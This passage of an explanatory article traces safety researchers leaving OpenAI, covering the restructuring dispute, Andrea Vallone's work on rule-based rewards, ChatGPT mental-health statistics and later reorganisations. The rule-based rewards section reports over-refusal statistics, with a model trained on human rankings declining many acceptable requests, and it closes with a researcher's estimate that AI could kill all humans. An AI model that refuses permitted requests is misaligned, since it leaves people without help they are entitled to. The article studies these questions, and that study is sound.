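A nonprofit then controlled OpenAI's commercial arm. In May 2023, Altman had told the US Senate that this control was a safeguard, as were limits on what investors and employees could earn. The December 2024 plan would turn the commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, which pursues profit alongside a stated social purpose, and let it run its own operations. The nonprofit would keep shares but lose control, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*.

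In remarks published by Futurism, Markov said the nonprofit's directors had a legal duty to follow the charter and its goal of benefiting humanity, but directors of the new corporation "would have no such fiduciary duty".

The former employees illustrated the danger with one clause of the charter. OpenAI had promised that if another safety-minded project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help that project. A nonprofit board could order this even if it made the company's shares worthless. Shareholders in control of the company would have a strong reason to refuse, and the former employees expected them to press OpenAI to catch up, perhaps by cutting corners on safety.

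They also argued that nonprofit control had been part of the bargain when they took their jobs. OpenAI had used it to recruit people who worried about AI safety, and some had turned down offers from Google or Anthropic because of it. Leike did not sign the brief, but he also objected to the restructuring, which he called "not what I signed up for".

OpenAI replied that "our nonprofit isn't going anywhere" and that its mission would stay the same. The former employees had warned that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear, so the reply did not address their objection. The company did not respond directly to what Markov had written about Altman.

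OpenAI had a better argument when it pointed out that Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked, was itself a public benefit corporation. Markov's choice of employer would be hard to explain if he thought only a nonprofit could be trusted to develop AGI, but his complaint was narrower. He objected that OpenAI had hired people on the promise of nonprofit control and now planned to give it up. Anthropic had never made that promise, and it has an outside check in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body that oversees the company.

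The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, refused to accept the former employees' brief because it mostly offered facts, which in her view did not help her with the legal questions. She was deciding motions to dismiss parts of the case, so she had to assume the plaintiff's facts were true and decide whether the claims would be legally valid. Her refusal therefore doesn't show whether she believed Markov. She had accepted a brief from the advocacy group Encode earlier in the case, when Musk wanted her to halt the restructuring until trial.

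The trial did not settle the matter either. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal. Altman had also testified before the verdict. When Musk's lawyer asked about his honesty, he said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Fortune, 2026).

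### Farewell note and sworn declaration

Schulman was saying goodbye to people he had worked with for almost nine years, and Altman was among his readers. People seldom list a company's failings in such notes, and nobody would have challenged him for being too generous. Markov was writing to persuade a judge, so he had reason to choose the facts that hurt OpenAI most. But he signed under penalty of perjury and risked prosecution if he lied. That risk applies more to his account of events than to his opinion of Altman's character, since he swore only that he had come to hold that opinion.

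OpenAI had dropped the threat in its exit agreements to cancel departing employees' shares more than two months before Schulman wrote his statement, so fear of losing shares explains his praise less well than it might explain Sutskever's in May. But as a co-founder, Schulman still had friendships and a reputation to protect. Markov could hardly have made his declaration under the old terms without risking his savings.

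Schulman is the better witness on whether OpenAI supported alignment research. He ran the work and dealt with the leaders who paid for it, while Markov's doubts about OpenAI's commitment to safety rested largely on his distrust of Altman. Markov has the stronger evidence on the exit agreements, which Schulman did not discuss. Both accounts could be true, because a company can pay for alignment research while its chief executive misleads the staff about their contracts.

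Schulman was proud to have helped build "an unusual and unprecedented company with a public benefit mission", while Markov thought the mission had served mainly to recruit people like himself. But Schulman wrote four months before OpenAI announced the restructuring that hardened Markov's view, so his praise was not a defence of that plan.

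## Andrea Vallone, and where other safety staff went

Andrea Vallone was the last of the five to move. She had spent three years at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, she founded OpenAI's model policy team, which decided how models should respond in sensitive situations and trained them to do so. She worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. Field (2026) reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* that she also helped develop the training behind rule-based rewards.

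### How rule-based rewards work

Vallone and nine co-authors proposed having a language model apply safety rules directly during training, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). Human feedback can also teach a model a safety policy, if the people who rank answers for the reward model follow written guidelines, but the paper describes how their rankings can go wrong. When some of OpenAI's annotators ranked replies to users who mentioned self-harm, they favoured ones that gave an American suicide hotline, which is no help to someone in another country. Correcting such a mistake often means collecting the rankings again.

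They start with a policy that matches each kind of request to a type of response. The model should answer a harmless question in full and briefly refuse a request for malware. If a user seems suicidal, it should acknowledge their feelings but decline to describe methods.

The researchers then break the ideal response down into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, for example that it contains a short apology, declines the request, or criticises the user. Rules rank the possible combinations of propositions. For a malware request, a short, polite refusal ranks above a scolding one, and both rank above working code.

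Next, a second language model, the grader, judges each proposition separately. The probability it gives to "yes" becomes the proposition's score. Language models are better at narrow questions like these than at applying a whole policy at once, but the grader has to be large. On examples the researchers had labelled by hand, average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest.

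Each score then needs a weight. The researchers generate four answers to every request. If the model should refuse, these are one perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with the forbidden content. They already know the right order, so they can adjust the weights until the total reward reproduces it:

R_total = R_ordinary + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

R_ordinary is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, each φ is one of the grader's scores, and each w is that score's weight. For every pair of answers, the fitting procedure minimises max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)), which is zero when the better answer scores at least one point higher.

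Suppose a user asks for malware, and the ordinary reward model ranks the possible responses in the wrong order: 2.0 for working code, 1.5 for a scolding refusal and 1.2 for a polite refusal. Suppose also that the fitted weights add 1 for refusing, subtract 1.5 for criticising the user and subtract 2 for complying. If the grader is certain about every proposition, the totals become 0 for the code, 1.0 for the scolding refusal and 2.2 for the polite one. Reinforcement learning then trains the model to earn a high total.

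Each type of response has only about twenty weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. If the policy changes, the researchers can rewrite a proposition and refit the weights.

### Safety against over-refusal

Mu and colleagues compared this method with training on human safety rankings. In the main test, members of the team judged answers without knowing which model had written them. The rule-trained model avoided forbidden content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of the acceptable requests. The model trained on human rankings produced no forbidden content, but it answered only 84.7% of the acceptable requests. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two figures, was 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the model trained on human rankings.

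This score counts refusing a harmless question as seriously as giving a harmful answer. Even a model with no safety training scored 95.8, higher than the model trained on human rankings. A company mainly worried about harmful answers might still choose to train on human rankings, because on unsafe requests from real chat logs, only 0.2% of that model's answers contained forbidden content, compared with about 4% for the rule-trained model.

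The method was weaker on the kind of conversation that Vallone later worked on. At the default settings, the model did poorly at refusing self-harm requests with empathy, so the researchers had to show it more of these requests during training. They also expected the method to be harder to apply where it is difficult to write down what makes an answer good. A grader can spot an apology in a single reply, but may need to see weeks of conversation to notice that a user is growing dependent on a chatbot, because each reply can look kind on its own.

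OpenAI later moved away from treating safety as a choice between answering and refusing. The method it used for GPT-5, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards the model for whatever help it can safely give. This suits a person in distress better, since a flat refusal may be the wrong response.

### Distress and dependence among ChatGPT users

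Vallone wrote on LinkedIn that she had spent the past year leading research on how models should respond to signs of emotional over-reliance or early mental distress, "a question with almost no established precedents." By then, several families had filed wrongful-death suits over conversations with chatbots. According to Field, safeguards are especially likely to fail in long conversations.

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated how common these conversations were and how much a 3 October update to GPT-5 had improved the answers. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors had contributed by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the approach. The post names no individual researchers, so it is unclear how much Vallone contributed to the results.

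| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Fall in unwanted responses, live traffic | Fall as judged by clinicians | Score on automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | about 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million users, so 0.15% is roughly 1.2 million people a week. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* gave a total of about three million users with signs of serious mental health emergencies. That figure matches the sum of the three shares, but the sum double-counts some users who appear in more than one category. It also treats every case of strong attachment as an emergency.

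The shares are uncertain. If 700 people in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce about 1,000 false alarms, more than the 700 real cases. OpenAI acknowledged this problem and warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

OpenAI's headline claim was that the update had reduced unwanted responses in live traffic by 65 to 80% compared with the August version of GPT-5. It counted a response as unwanted if it did not fully comply with OpenAI's own guidelines, which outside experts had reviewed. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found a smaller improvement, of 39 to 52%. The two results measure different things, and the clinicians did not confirm the larger figure.

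The automated scores need the most caution. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the new tests, and the company built those tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score poorly. On OpenAI's older self-harm tests, scores rose less, from 87% to 93% when users expressed intent and from 81% to 89% when they asked for instructions.

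The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. A score of 97% therefore means that the model closely follows OpenAI's guidelines on a matter where clinicians often disagree.

### Vallone's departure

News of Vallone's resignation came out in November 2025. Gizmodo, relying on *Wired*, reported that she would leave at the end of the year. On 15 January 2026 she announced on LinkedIn that she had joined Anthropic's alignment team, where she reports to Leike. She said she was "eager to continue my research", with a focus on using alignment and fine-tuning to shape how Claude behaves in new situations.

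In the posts that Field quotes, Vallone describes her research and makes no complaint about OpenAI. But in February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported, citing two people familiar with her exit, that OpenAI had given her the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). Vallone did not respond to the *Financial Times*' request for comment.

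Vallone's two unnamed acquaintances may have meant that nobody could do the job, or that OpenAI's interest in keeping people on ChatGPT worked against it. Only the second would be a criticism of the company. Vallone went on to do similar research at Anthropic, which suggests she did not think the question was hopeless.

The same article lists her among senior staff who left because OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT. She worked on ChatGPT, so that explanation fits her badly. It is a much better fit for Jerry Tworek, a vice-president of research who wanted to study how models could keep learning from new data. People close to him said OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, replied that long-term research still received most of the company's compute.

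Tworek's case is relevant to Leike's complaint about chips because, by 2025 at least, safety researchers were not the only ones who struggled to get them for work outside the main product. Several people told the newspaper that researchers outside language models often got too little computing power to test their ideas, and that the image and video teams also felt neglected.

Vallone's job title changed, but she stayed in much the same field. Anthropic's *Alignment* page lists designing Claude's "ideal persona" among the team's tasks, alongside research on the risks of future models. OpenAI had split these two kinds of work between Vallone's team and Superalignment. Sam Bowman, a leader of Anthropic's team, welcomed her by writing that he was proud of how seriously the company took the question of how an AI system should behave.

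### Other destinations

The rule-based rewards paper had ten authors, and at least five have since left OpenAI: Vallone, Schulman, Lilian Weng, Johannes Heidecke and Joshua Achiam. Only Vallone and Schulman are known to have gone to Anthropic, and Schulman stayed there for about five months.

OpenAI had already lost many safety staff by the summer of 2024. In August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement, that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AI had left within several months. His estimate did not cover people like Vallone, who worked on the safety of current products.

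| Person | Role at OpenAI | Left | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-leader of Superalignment | May 2024 | His own company |
| Miles Brundage | Head of AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Independent policy research |
| Lilian Weng | Head of safety systems | 2024 | Thinking Machines Lab |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Former leader of safety teams | July 2026 | Unknown |
| Johannes Heidecke | Head of safety systems | Summer 2026 | Unknown |
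| Joshua Achiam | Chief futurist, former head of mission alignment | Summer 2026 | Unknown |

Brundage, whose team advised OpenAI and governments on preparing for AGI, explained his departure more fully than most. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported that he objected to increasingly tight limits on what he could publish and planned to start or join a nonprofit. He thought people would take warnings about AI more seriously from someone outside the industry, and a job at Anthropic would not have given him that credibility.

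Altman had commented on drafts of Brundage's farewell essay, and Brundage still encouraged people to work at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI. The company offered him funding, computing credits and early access to models, but he had not decided whether to agree, because accepting might compromise his independence.

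Weng joined the company Murati founded, as did Schulman after leaving Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported the exits of Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal in 2026 but did not say where they were going. They left around the same time as the heads of several commercial departments, while OpenAI was preparing to go public. Greg Brockman was rebuilding the leadership, and one unnamed source called the wider departures a long-overdue removal of underperforming leaders. The source did not single out the safety staff, so the remark does little to explain why they left.

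### The reorganisations of 2026

OpenAI also kept moving safety work between teams. When Brundage left in October 2024, OpenAI broke up his AGI Readiness team and moved its economists under the new chief economist. In February 2026, it closed its mission alignment team, transferred the seven employees and made their leader, Achiam, "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*.

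OpenAI created this group in September 2024 to promote its mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the group Superalignment's successor, but the comparison is loose, since seven people with that task could hardly have replaced a research team of about 25.

In a larger change in July 2026, Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Heidecke left after two years in charge of safety systems, and Saachi Jain replaced him temporarily. Chen told staff that safety work should be integrated with the development of new models and have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

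OpenAI had given similar reasons for ending Superalignment. Chen's reasoning has some merit, because researchers who see a model only just before its launch can do little to change how it was made. Critics again preferred a separate team, which they thought would have more power to delay a product. The board's safety committee can still delay a release, but it relies on information from the company's staff, who now answer to the people building the models.

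At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) describes the reason as breaches of the company's rules on sensitive information. The three maintain that OpenAI penalised them for putting safety first, according to *OpenAI Fires 3 Safety Researchers Over 'Breach Of Trust'* (Pandey, 2026).

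### A resignation from Anthropic

Anthropic has also lost people over safety. Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Like the five, he had moved from one company to the other, but he worked on pretraining, the initial training of a model on large amounts of text, rather than on safety. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards AI that improves itself.

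Stanciuc explains that Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not dismiss it as fake. In his view, researchers see the dangers clearly and carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also argued that private companies should not decide on their own whether to develop such systems.

This complaint differs from Leike's. Leike thought OpenAI had the wrong priorities, and he could hope to find better ones at another company. If competition is the cause of the problem, as Coxon believes, changing employers does not help, and a researcher who joins the more careful company makes it a stronger competitor.

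Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His personal estimate of the chance was more than 10% within ten years. But he also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, so he agreed with Coxon about the danger but not that the company was acting irresponsibly. He stayed in his job.
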